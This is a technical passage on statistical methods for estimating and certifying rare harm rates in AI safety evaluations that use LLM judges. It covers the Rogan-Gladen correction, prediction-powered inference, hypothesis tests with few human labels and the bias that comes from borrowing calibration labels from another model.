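A larger, older test also supports the Lang-Reiczigel interval. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, simulated almost a million data sets from 1,000 settings. The Lang-Reiczigel interval had coverage near 95%, as did a slightly shorter Bayesian interval. All the traditional intervals had coverage far below 95%. These included Clopper-Pearson, which guarantees coverage only for the flag rate, because Flor and colleagues corrected its limits as if sensitivity and specificity were known exactly. Rogan and Gladen's interval includes the calibration error but relies on the normal approximation, and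 its coverage was also too low. Flor and colleagues drew the prevalence evenly from 0% to 100%, so only about ten of their 1,000 settings would have had a rate below 1%.

Lee and colleagues also tried the method on real labels from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They estimated six models' win rates in the human votes, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They split the votes at random 100 times, with 10% for calibration and 90% for testing. The 95% intervals contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits, while the raw judge scores were clearly biased for all six models. This is encouraging, but the splits reuse the same votes, so they are a weaker test than 100 fresh data sets. The intervals were also 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which may be acceptable for win rates that ranged from 21% to 85%, but not for a harm rate of 1%.

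### Which outputs people should label

Since the two halves of the calibration set contribute so unequally, an evaluator can narrow the interval by dividing the labels better. The rule of Lee and colleagues, written for harm, is

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/f − 1) × √( (1 − c)/(1 − s) )

The rule calls for labeling more harmless outputs when flags are rare and when the judge makes relatively more mistakes on harmless outputs. The evaluator first labels a small pilot, for example ten outputs of each kind, to estimate the two error rates. In the worked example, the ratio of harmless to harmful outputs is 11.8, so 500 labels divide into 461 harmless outputs and 39 harmful ones. The half-width of the confidence interval would then be 1.58 points, compared with 1.69 for the original 400 and 100, and 2.1 for an equal split. The rule assumes that the judge is nearly perfect, so that the flag rate can stand in for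 the harm rate. That assumption fails in the example, where two thirds of the flags are wrong. The best split there is about 485 to 15, but it would narrow the half-width only to 1.56.

At a harm rate of 1.2%, people would have to check more than 3,000 random outputs to find 39 harmful ones. Evaluators will therefore take harmful examples from somewhere else, such as successful attacks on other models, and the calibration set will contain a much larger share of harmful outputs than the test set.

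A simpler correction multiplies the judge's flag rate by the share of its calibration flags that were right, but this overestimates harm when harm is more common in the calibration set than in the test set. Here, 85 of the 93 calibration flags were right, or 91%, compared with only about a third of the flags in the test set. Multiplying the 3% flag rate by 91% gives a harm rate of 2.7%, more than twice the Rogan-Gladen estimate. The Rogan-Gladen estimator avoids this error because it uses the judge's accuracy on harmful and harmless outputs separately. When Lee and colleagues held the true harm rate at 50% in the test set and varied it from 25% to 75% in the calibration set, this estimator stayed unbiased, but the others they tried were biased.

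*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which proposes a rival method based on continuous judge scores, confirmed this in its own test. The average size of the Rogan-Gladen bias was below 0.007, while the rival method's bias reached 0.14 in either direction. The rival method needed far fewer human labels when the two mixes matched. However, even a bias of 0.007 (0.7 percentage points) would be more than half of the harm rate in the example.

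The correction requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in the calibration set and the test set. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that answer length, style or the type of prompt could change them, and suggest estimating them separately for short and long answers, for example. This assumption is the main concern in a safety test, because if the harmful calibration examples are blatant and the model's real failures are subtle, the measured sensitivity is too high and the corrected harm rate too low.

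Instead of calibrating a judge, the same people could label a random sample of the model's outputs and ignore the judge. Six harmful outputs among 500 would give a Clopper-Pearson interval of about 0.4% to 2.6%, which is narrower than the 0% to 2.7% from 10,000 judge labels and a calibration set of 500. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which the judge is worth having when calibration labels come from a random sample. Given unlimited judge labels and a large calibration set, it is

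h(1 − h) ≥ [ (1 − h)c(1 − c) + h s(1 − s) ] / J²

The judge in the example meets this condition only for harm rates between about 3.5% and 81%. To meet it at a harm rate of 1.2% with the same sensitivity, the judge would need a specificity of about 99.3%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues assessed on Chatbot Arena met the condition at any win rate, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers. An evaluator can use both human and judge labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this correction with prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the judge's labels using its errors on a small human-labelled sample.

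### How often judges are wrong

Few sensitivities and specificities have been published for the judges used in current safety evaluations. The largest comparison of harm judges, *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), measures how much they disagree. It compared two widely used judges, from the HarmBench and StrongREJECT benchmarks, on 5.27 million outputs. The share of attacks that they counted as successful differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and by up to 24% for particular models. Disagreement on this scale shows that at least one judge is often wrong, but not which one or in which direction. Both judges are now old and small, with 13 billion and 2 billion parameters.

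The variation between models is more worrying than the size of the gap. The four models in Beyer and colleagues' plot are all versions of one base model, Mistral 7B, yet the gap between the judges differed greatly among them. They also cite an earlier finding that a judge raised more false flags on models with a defence called circuit breakers than on ordinary ones. Assuming the same specificity for all models would then make the defence look weaker than it is, and anyone who reuses calibration labels from another model risks this error.

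Beyer and colleagues recommend checking the judge on about 100 outputs for each new attack or defence. A sample of that size would expose a judge that has stopped working, but it is too small when the harm rate is near 1%. Even if the judge raised no false flags on 100 harmless outputs, the upper limit on its false-flag rate would be 3% by the rule of three, which equals the entire flag rate in the worked example.

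Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, used a more recent judge, GPT-5.4, for a task unrelated to harm, which was to decide whether two criticisms of a scientific paper were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. Given three errors on 94 dissimilar pairs, the false-flag rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. That range is narrow enough for measuring common events, but a harm judge with the same uncertainty would be almost useless for estimating a harm rate of 1%.

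Beyer and colleagues warn that false flags also accumulate when an evaluator samples many answers to a prompt and counts the attack as successful if any answer is flagged. If the judge has a specificity of 0.98 and its mistakes are independent, 100 harmless answers have an 87% chance of producing at least one false flag.

All these rates depend on the human labels being correct, but people miss harm too. If four of the eight "false" flags in the worked example were right and the human labellers had missed the harm, the specificity would rise to 0.99 and the corrected harm rate would double from 1.2% to 2.4%. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people independently checked 80 conversations with a commercial ordering agent for defects. One found 15 defective conversations and the other found nine, and in seven of their eight disagreements one of them had missed a defect.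 A second person should therefore read every output that the judge flagged and the first person passed. These outputs are usually few, but they determine most of the result. To avoid a one-sided check, the second person should also recheck a random sample of the remaining labels.

### When the correction fails

The correction divides by J, so it becomes unstable when J is close to zero, meaning that the judge's flags are nearly unrelated to harm. A judge at chance flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often, so its flag rate carries no information about the harm rate. Even a judge with a specificity of 0.98 has J = 0.03 if it catches only 5% of harmful outputs, and an error of one percentage point in its false-flag rate then moves the estimated harm rate by about 33 points. Edwards and colleagues note that the formula still works for a judge that is reliably worse than chance, since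 one can reverse its labels.

Lee and colleagues consider a judge that is right with the same probability q on harmful and harmless outputs, and a calibration set split equally between the two. They prove that the corrected estimate has less bias than the raw one once the calibration set has about 2q/(2q − 1)² labels. This is three labels for q = 0.9 and 30 for q = 0.6. These thresholds concern only bias, so they can't be used to decide how many labels a useful interval needs.

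Negative estimates are more common than an unstable J. They occur whenever the flag rate is lower than the estimated false-flag rate. This would happen in about 9% of repetitions with the worked example's true values, and in about half if the model did no harm. In the simulations by Flor and colleagues, 4% of the estimates fell below 0 or above 1. Evaluators usually report a negative estimate as zero. Kim and colleagues do this, so any flag rate below their judge's false-flag rate of 3.2% becomes a corrected rate of zero. Readers may then take a zero caused by noisy calibration as evidence that the model did no harm. An evaluator should publish the interval and the uncorrected value beside the zero. A strongly negative value may also mean that the judge behaves differently on the test outputs than on the calibration set, in which case Flor and colleagues advise against correcting until the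 evaluator knows why.

Correction can also make the estimate worse on average, because it removes bias but adds variance. It lowers the mean squared error (squared bias plus variance) only if the squared bias it removes is larger than the variance it adds. In the worked example, correction reduces the typical error from 1.8 points, almost all of it bias, to 0.86. With fewer than about 87 harmless calibration outputs instead of 400, the corrected rate would have a larger error than the raw flag rate. At a true harm rate of 11.8%, where the judge's errors cancel, correcting with the original calibration set would triple the typical error, from 0.32 to 0.98 points.

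In the Chatbot Arena data, correction made the rankings less accurate when GPT-4.1 was the judge and only 10% of the votes were used for calibration. The raw scores put the six models in the right order in 86% of the splits, and the corrected scores did so in 46%. When 40% of the votes were used for calibration, the corrected scores did better, with 75% against 61%. With two less accurate judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, correction helped even with the small calibration set. These results do not justify using the raw interval, which is narrow around the wrong value unless the harm rate is near the point where the judge's errors cancel. An evaluator would already need to know the approximate harm rate to know that it was near that point.

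The most extreme failure was in an automatic quality gate that the ordering agent's maker ran, which was meant to flag bad conversations. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. With a flag rate of zero, the Rogan-Gladen numerator is c − 1, so the corrected rate is zero or negative for any judge better than chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no correction can recover the true rate from a gate that flags nothing.

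The AI judge noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but these notes had no effect on the gate, which responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few hard-coded checks. The judge's scoring form also had no category for errors in the shopping cart or the order confirmation, so the judge filed 113 of 114 notes about such errors under "brand voice". A calibration set labelled only with the judge's scores would have missed the disconnect between the judge and the gate. The evaluator has to calibrate the final flag that enters the harm rate, because every rule and threshold between the judge and the count can change it.

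The failure comes from the gate's sensitivity, though Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the zero flag rate. The flag rate f is at least hs, where h is the harm rate and s is the sensitivity, so the harm rate is at most f/s, whatever the specificity. After no flags in 100 independent outputs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on f is 2.95%. The corresponding bound on the harm rate is 3.5% if the sensitivity is known to be 0.85, but 59% if it is 0.05. The gate caught none of the 23 defects, so its sensitivity could be zero, in which case the absence of flags puts no upper limit on the harm rate.

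## Certifying a failure rate with few human labels

A developer often has to show only that a harm rate is below a fixed limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) treat this as a hypothesis test in *Noisy but Valid*. The test assumes that the harm rate h is at or above the limit a, and it certifies the model only if the data make that assumption implausible. A false certification is more dangerous than a missed one, so its probability should be at most 5%. The power of the test is the probability that it certifies a model whose harm rate is below the limit. Certifying a model this way amounts to finding a one-sided 95% upper bound on h that is below the limit.

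Feng and colleagues ran their tests on simulated labels and on three data sets with human labels. On SafeRLHF, a failure was an unsafe answer from Alpaca 7B, a small early chatbot. The other two data sets were Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, and a collection of tweets. On these, small language models had to detect toxic or hateful text, and a failure was a wrong classification. Four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters served as judges.

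The simplest test uses only the human labels. If people label m random outputs and find a share ĥ_H harmful, the test certifies the model when

ĥ_H ≤ a − 1.645 × √( a(1 − a)/m )

The test calculates the standard error from the limit rather than the observed rate, so the standard error stays above zero even when none of the labelled outputs are harmful. In the main simulation, the limit was 25% and people labelled 100 outputs. This gives a threshold of 17.9%, so the test certifies a model if at most 17 of the 100 outputs are harmful. A model with a harm rate of exactly 25% passes 3.8% of the time, and one with a harm rate of 15% passes 76% of the time.

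### The limit on the judge's scale

To get more power from the same 100 labels, Feng and colleagues add a large set of outputs that only a judge has labelled. Their "noisy" test compares the judge's flag rate with a translated limit. A model whose harm rate is exactly a has an expected flag rate of

a′ = (1 − c) + a(s + c − 1)

where s is the judge's sensitivity and c its specificity. As long as the judge is better than chance, the harm rate is below a exactly when the expected flag rate is below a′. For a judge with s = c = 0.95, a limit of 25% on harm becomes a limit of 27.5% on flags.

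The evaluator has to estimate s and c from the human-labelled outputs, of which m₁ are harmful and m₀ harmless, so the translated limit is uncertain too. The test therefore certifies the model only if the flag rate among the n judge-labelled outputs is below

â′ − 1.645 × √( â′(1 − â′)/n + a² ŝ(1 − ŝ)/m₁ + (1 − a)² ĉ(1 − ĉ)/m₀ )

The first term under the root is the sampling variance of the flag rate for a model exactly at the limit. The other two are the variances of the estimated sensitivity and specificity, multiplied by a² and (1 − a)² respectively, because a one-point error in sensitivity moves a′ by a points and a one-point error in specificity moves it by 1 − a points.

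Suppose the model's harm rate is 15%, so that about 15 of the 100 human labels are harmful, and the judge labels another 10,000 outputs. The three terms correspond to standard errors of 0.45, 1.41 and 1.77 percentage points, which combine to 2.31. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels. The threshold is 27.5% minus 1.645 times 2.31 points, or 23.7%. The model's expected flag rate is 18.5%, so it would pass easily.

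The test is the Rogan-Gladen correction in another form. The gap between the flag rate and â′ equals the gap between the corrected harm rate and a, multiplied by ŝ + ĉ − 1. Working on the flag scale avoids dividing by that number but adds no information about harm.

### What the proof guarantees

Feng and colleagues claim finite-sample control of false certifications, although the 1.645 comes from the normal distribution. Their theorem limits the probability of a false certification to 5% plus a remainder of the order of

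1/√n + 1/√m₁ + 1/√m₀

The remainder comes from the Berry-Esseen inequality, which limits how far the distribution of an average can be from a normal curve at a given sample size. The theorem doesn't specify the remainder's constant factor. With six harmful outputs among the human labels, 1/√m₁ is 0.41, so the theorem could allow far more than 5%. Its guarantee is a large-sample one, like that of any interval based on the central limit theorem. Feng and colleagues concede that the approximation may be poor for tiny calibration sets or rare failures, and they suggest using Clopper-Pearson bounds in those cases.

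The proof also assumes that outputs are independent, that both sets come from the same population, and that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in each. The threshold's variance terms have the same flaw as the Wald interval. With six harmful calibration outputs and a true sensitivity of 0.85, the judge has a 38% chance of catching all six, which would make the sensitivity term zero.

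Feng and colleagues state the theorem for a given human-labelled calibration set, but their proof averages over the errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity. The 5% error rate therefore applies across repetitions of the whole evaluation, with new human labels each time. If the calibration set is fixed and there are thousands of judge labels, the flag rate barely varies, so the test certifies a given model almost always or almost never. A developer whose misleading calibration set produces a false certification will usually get the same result on new outputs.

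This happens in one of the paper's examples. The classifier was wrong on 41% of tweets, above the 30% limit, so it should have failed. Among 25 human-labelled tweets, the judge flagged all eight wrong classifications and nine of the 17 correct ones. Its estimated false-flag rate was therefore 52.9%, which put the translated limit at 67.0%. The judge's flag rate was 44.7%, low enough for the noisy test to certify the classifier.

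But the Rogan-Gladen estimate for these numbers is −17%, a clear sign that the calibration set was misleading. An evaluator who computed this estimate before accepting the certificate would have had a reason to collect more labels.

The standard errors in this example and three similar ones match the formula only if n is 25, the number of human labels, not the size of the judge-labelled set. A large n would not change any of the four decisions.

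### PPI and PPI++

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same two sets without estimating the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it for any machine-learning predictor, with no assumptions about how the predictor works. Applied to a judge, the method starts from the flag rate in the large set and subtracts the judge's average error, measured where both kinds of label exist:

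ĥ(PPI) = f̂ − (f̂_H − ĥ_H)

Here f̂ is the flag rate among the n outputs with only judge labels, and f̂_H is the flag rate among the m human-labelled outputs. The same formula can be rearranged to start from the human labels. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add an adjustable weight λ on the judge:

ĥ(λ) = ĥ_H + λ(f̂ − f̂_H)

A weight of 1 gives PPI, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. Suppose 500 random outputs include eight that people call harmful (1.6%) and 20 that the judge flags (4%), while the judge flags only 3% of the large set. The human-labelled sample probably contains too many suspicious outputs, so its harm rate should be adjusted downward. PPI subtracts the full one-percentage-point difference between the judge's two rates, which gives 0.6%. The best weight for these data is about 0.34, which gives 1.3%.

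For any fixed weight λ, the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. The human labels supply an unbiased ĥ_H. Both f̂ and f̂_H estimate the judge's flag rate on the same population, so their difference is zero on average, and so is λ times that difference. Even a judge that flags at random or confuses harmful with harmless can therefore add noise to the estimate but not bias.

However, the human-labelled outputs must be a random sample of the same population. The calibration set in the previous section does not meet this requirement, because its 100 harmful and 400 harmless outputs were chosen separately. The judge flagged 93 of those 500 outputs (18.6%), while 20% were harmful. With a flag rate of 3% in the test set, PPI would give 3% − (18.6% − 20%) = 4.4%, compared with a Rogan-Gladen estimate of 1.2%. PPI needs the same mix of harmful and harmless outputs in both sets but, unlike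 the Rogan-Gladen method, makes no assumption about the judge's error rates.

The variance of the weighted estimate follows from the variances of its parts. The human-labelled outputs enter both ĥ_H and f̂_H, so there is also a covariance. An output is both harmful and flagged with probability hs, so the covariance between the two labels is hs − hf, which simplifies to h(1 − h)J, with J = s + c − 1. The variance is therefore

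variance of ĥ(λ) = h(1 − h)/m + λ² f(1 − f)(1/n + 1/m) − 2λ h(1 − h)J/m

The second term is the noise that the judge adds, and the third is the noise that it removes. Setting the slope with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

λ* = [ n/(n + m) ] × h(1 − h)J / ( f(1 − f) )

*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) notes the close connection between this weight and the correlation r between the human and judge labels. Putting λ* back into the formula makes the connection explicit:

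smallest variance = [ h(1 − h)/m ] × ( 1 − r² n/(n + m) ), with r² = h(1 − h)J²/( f(1 − f) )

If the judge performs at chance, J, r and the best weight λ* are all zero, and the estimate uses only the human labels. If the judge is perfect, r is 1 and the variance falls to h(1 − h)/(n + m), the same as if people had labelled all n + m items. The variance is a parabola in λ with its minimum at λ*, so plain PPI (λ = 1) has lower variance than human labels alone (λ = 0) only if λ* is above one half.

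PPI++ estimates λ* from the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the result as essentially never worse than using human labels alone or plain PPI. Their proof of 95% coverage holds in the limit of many labels. The proof that the estimate is exactly unbiased no longer applies, because it requires choosing the weight independently of the human labels.

### Error rates, power and the oracle gap

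Feng and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times and report that all methods kept false certifications to about 5%. But the tests of this claim were much easier than most safety evaluations. In the simulation, harm rates ran from 1% to 50% and the limit was 25%, so false certifications were possible only for models with harm rates of at least 25%. On the real data sets, they varied the limit from 1% to 99% while the failure rate stayed fixed, at 41% in the tweet examples. A false certification is most likely when the harm rate is at the limit, and these experiments provide little evidence about that case when the limit is near 1%.

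They plot the power of each test without giving numerical values, but their formulas allow a direct comparison. The table assumes a harm rate of 15%, a limit of 25%, 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a judge sensitivity of 0.95. Its values use the normal approximation, which gives the test with human labels alone a power of 79% instead of the exact 76%.

| Test | Judge's false-flag rate 5% | 25% | 50% |
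|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Noisy test | 99% | 57% | 27% |
| PPI | over 99% | 76% | 62% |
| PPI++ | over 99% | 95% | 91% |
| Noisy test with the judge's errors known | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

With an accurate judge, all of the methods are much better than human labels alone. When the judge's false-flag rate is 25% or more, the noisy test makes poor use of the human labels, and so does plain PPI, to a lesser extent. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' experiments, in which the PPI methods usually had more power than the noisy test, especially with poor judges.

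However, the table makes the PPI methods look better than they are. Their tests compute the standard error from the observed harm rate, as the Wald interval does, while the other tests compute it from the limit. A model below the limit usually has a lower observed rate, which makes the standard error smaller and the test easier to pass. With this kind of standard error, human labels alone would have a power of 88%. At a false-flag rate of 50%, the judge therefore accounts for only about three points of PPI++'s apparent 12-point advantage over human labels. A drawback of the easier test is that, with human labels alone, it would certify a model exactly at the 25% limit 6.3% of the time.

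Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which the noisy test has more power than human labels alone:

J² > [ a² s(1 − s)/h + (1 − a)² c(1 − c)/(1 − h) ] / ( h(1 − h) )

When the limit equals the harm rate, this is the condition that Lee and colleagues derived for the Rogan-Gladen estimate. The condition is harder to meet when the limit is well above the harm rate, because an error in the estimated sensitivity then changes the translated limit more.

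The bottom row of the table is what Feng and colleagues call the oracle, a noisy test in which the evaluator knows the judge's exact sensitivity and specificity. The difference between it and the other rows shows how much is lost by estimating those two rates from 100 labels. One proposal for closing this "oracle gap" is to restrict the estimates to a plausible range, such as a sensitivity between 0.5 and 1. In their experiments, this increased power, especially with fewer than 50 human labels. However, the narrowest ranges lay within 1% of the true values, which an evaluator could not know. If the assumed range is wrong, the test can certify unsafe models too often.

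They also suggest that combining PPI with an explicit model of the judge's errors might close the gap. Chen and colleagues proved a result that makes this unlikely unless the model uses outside information.

### The most precise estimate from the same labels

Chen and colleagues used semiparametric efficiency theory to find the lowest variance an estimate can have when people label a random subset of outputs and a judge labels all of them. This minimum applies to well-behaved estimates in large samples, when no further assumptions are made about the data. The estimate that reaches it is named after the efficient influence function, a formula for how much each observation moves the result.

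For yes-or-no labels, the evaluator uses the human labels to find the share of harmful outputs among those the judge flagged, μ̂(1), and among those it passed, μ̂(0). The evaluator then assigns each output, with or without a human label, the share for its group and averages these values to estimate the harm rate. The full formula also adds the average difference between the human labels and their assigned values, but with two groups this difference is exactly zero.

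In the sample of 500 above, suppose seven of the 20 flagged outputs and one of the 480 that passed were harmful. Then μ̂(1) is 35% and μ̂(0) is 0.21%. Across all 10,500 outputs, the judge flagged 320, or 3.05%. The estimated harm rate is 0.0305 × 35% + 0.9695 × 0.21%, or 1.3%, which matches the PPI++ estimate.

This agreement arises because the judge's label has only two values, and a straight line can pass through any two points. The slope of the line from μ(0) to μ(1) is h(1 − h)J/(f(1 − f)), which is the best PPI++ weight apart from the factor n/(n + m). PPI++ with the best weight therefore has the lowest possible variance in large samples. Plain PPI uses a slope of 1, which is correct only for a perfect judge. If the judge gives scores from 1 to 5, the relation between score and harm may be curved, and estimating a separate value for each score can be more precise than PPI++.

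Chen and colleagues also show that the maximum likelihood estimate reaches the same lowest variance as PPI++. This method models the judge's errors explicitly by fitting the harm rate, sensitivity and specificity together to all the labels. Better modelling of the same yes-or-no labels therefore cannot close the oracle gap in large samples, but more human labels, a better judge or reliable knowledge from elsewhere could close it. If the human labels are a random sample, the Rogan-Gladen estimate has a larger variance than even plain PPI for every imperfect judge that is better than chance.

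Their simulations support this ranking. Each setting had 1,000 data sets of 2,000 outputs, with human labels for about 20, 100 or 200 of the outputs in each data set. The harm rate ranged from 10% to 90%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity were 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. PPI++ and the efficient estimate gave nearly identical 90% intervals, typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of plain PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide. All the corrected methods had coverage near 90%, except that Rogan-Gladen coverage was often too high when there were few labels.

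The results were similar on real votes from Chatbot Arena for three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes each. Chen and colleagues used 10% of the votes as human labels, repeated the split 1,000 times, and tried GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The 90% intervals from PPI++ and the efficient estimate had close to 90% coverage and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan-Gladen.

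But the comparison doesn't include an interval computed from human labels alone. With 41 to 49 votes and a win rate near 50%, the textbook 90% interval is only about 24 to 26 points wide. The experiment therefore shows that PPI++ makes much better use of these judges than Rogan-Gladen does, but not that using the judges was better than relying on human labels alone.

### Six harms in 500 labels

When harm is rare, a judge can help only a little, even with the best method. Suppose the true harm rate is 1.2%, people label 500 random outputs, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.98 labels the same 500 outputs and 10,000 more.

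| Method | Standard error (points) | 95% half-width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| PPI | 0.67 | 1.32 |
| PPI++ or the efficient estimate | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.81 | 1.58 |
| Rogan-Gladen with the judge's errors known | 0.21 | 0.40 |

PPI++ narrows the interval as much as about 180 extra human labels would. Plain PPI widens it, because it gives the judge's labels a weight of 1 when the best weight is only 0.32. The judge's labels have a correlation of only about 0.53 with the human labels. Unlimited judge labels would narrow the PPI++ half-width from 0.82 to 0.81 points. Raising the judge's specificity to 0.998 would narrow it to 0.54 points, so improving the judge would help far more than running it on more outputs.

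The 500 human labels contain only about six harmful outputs, and the judge catches about five of them. PPI++ uses these few outputs to estimate the harm rate, the best weight and the standard error, so the normal approximation is doubtful. The ordinary one-sided 95% upper bound from human labels alone relies on the same approximation, and it falls below the true 1.2% whenever people find three or fewer harmful outputs. This happens in 15% of repetitions instead of the intended 5%.

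Chen and colleagues avoid much of this problem by computing their intervals in logits, where the standard error is the ordinary one divided by ĥ(1 − ĥ), and converting the limits back to probabilities. The resulting interval is lopsided, with a higher upper limit. The next table compares the bounds for an average result of six harmful outputs and gives the share of repetitions in which each bound would be lower than the true harm rate. The two shares for PPI++ are approximate, and a sample with no harmful outputs counts as a miss.

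| One-sided 95% bound | Typical value | Bound is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, ordinary formula | 2.0% | 15% |
| PPI++, ordinary formula | 1.9% | about 10% |
| Human labels, in logits | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| PPI++, in logits | 2.1% | about 4% |
| Human labels, Clopper-Pearson | 2.4% | 1.7% |

If the limit were also 1.2%, each miss would be a false certification. Feng and colleagues use the ordinary formula for their PPI tests and call it trivial to show that the false-certification rate stays below the chosen level. At this harm rate, the false-certification rate for PPI++ would be about twice that level. An evaluator can still gain from the judge by working in logits, but the resulting bound is only about a quarter of a percentage point below the exact bound from human labels.

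No simulation in these papers tests the coverage of PPI at a harm rate this low. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) reports roughly correct coverage for PPI when estimating an average, but its simulations varied how predictable the labels were, not how rare. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, whose lowest harm rate was 10%, so their samples of 20, 100 and 200 human labels contained about two, ten and 20 harmful outputs. Six harms in 500 labels is within that range of counts, and the number of harms largely determines how skewed the estimate is. However, their judges were much less accurate, and their coverage figures apply to two-sided 90% intervals in logits. Two-sided coverage can look correct even when most of the intervals that miss the true harm rate fall below it. With 20 labels and a 10% harm rate, 12% of samples contain no harmful output, and a logit interval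 around zero does not exist.

The noisy test is more cautious at low rates. In the example with a limit of 1.2%, it would falsely certify a model exactly at the limit only about 3% of the time. An overestimated false-flag rate raises the translated limit, but it also raises the estimated variance, which partly offsets the error. This caution gives the test low power. If the limit is 3% and the true harm rate is 1.2%, a test using only human labels certifies the model when at most eight of the labeled outputs are harmful, which happens 85% of the time. The noisy test would certify it only about 61% of the time. Even a judge with no false flags would not meet the condition for outperforming human labels here, because six harmful outputs are too few to measure a sensitivity of 0.85.

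## Calibration labels borrowed from another model

A developer can avoid paying for new human labels by reusing one model's labels for the next model, but this can make the better model look worse. The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the calibration set only to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, so reuse can work if these are the same for both models. James Fiedler of Indeed tested reuse in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. In the worst case, the corrected comparison put the better model 33 percentage points behind the other, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

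### One set of labels for two models

Fiedler compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, served as judges. They read each question and the small model's reasoning, but not its final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. The true labels came from the answer key. A random third of the questions (430 in mathematics, 239 in biology) formed the calibration set, and the rest were used for testing.

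For the borrowed correction, Fiedler treated Qwen as an older model with existing labels and Gemma 3 as a new model with none. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Maths, Mistral Large | Maths, Gemma 4 | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +0.3 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge labels | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
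| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, own labels, same total number | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |
| PPI++, own labels, twice as many | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) | −0.4 (−4.4 to 3.7) | +14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | +13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |

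In biology, the raw labels already favoured the wrong model, and the borrowed correction roughly doubled the error. Giving each model its own Rogan-Gladen correction removed the false confidence, but the intervals became about 100 points wide. Even in mathematics, where the two models were nearly tied, the borrowed correction led to a declared win for Qwen with both judges.

PPI++ did best, although three of its four biology intervals lie entirely above the true difference. Fiedler links this to the poor judges, but an unlucky split of the questions seems a likelier cause, because PPI++ with each model's own labels should be almost unbiased however poor the judge is. All four intervals come from the same split, so they would all be too high if the third of the questions used for calibration happened to favour Gemma 3. The intervals also leave out some of the variation between the test questions,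 which could by itself lower their coverage to about 89%.

A comparison between two models can also be correct by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large's raw labels overstated each model's accuracy by 39 points, but the difference they gave between the two models was 2.5 points, almost exactly the true 2.6.

### How a difference in J becomes bias

Statisticians call the quantity J = s + c − 1 from the previous two sections Youden's J. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show that a judge with the same error rates for two models shrinks the difference between their harm rates by the factor J:

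f_A − f_B = J × (h_A − h_B)

With a J of 0.38, a true difference of ten points appears as 3.8 points. The borrowed correction reverses this by dividing the raw difference by J. In biology, Mistral Large's J for Qwen was 0.382, so the correction changes the raw difference of −12.7 points to about −33.

The division goes wrong if the judge's error rates differ between the models. Let B be the model with labels and A the new one. The flag rate of A is (1 − c_A) + h_A J_A, but the borrowed correction uses B's values and computes (f_A + c_B − 1)/J_B. Substituting the flag rate and subtracting the true h_A gives

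bias = [ h_A (J_A − J_B) − (c_A − c_B) ] / J_B

Writing each J as s + c − 1 separates the two kinds of judge error:

bias = [ h_A (s_A − s_B) − (1 − h_A)(c_A − c_B) ] / J_B

B's own estimate doesn't have this bias, so the bias carries over in full to the comparison. A given change in the judge's behaviour causes a larger bias when J_B is smaller. Fiedler proves that any estimator that recovers the difference from the flag rates with shared calibration is subject to the factor 1/J.

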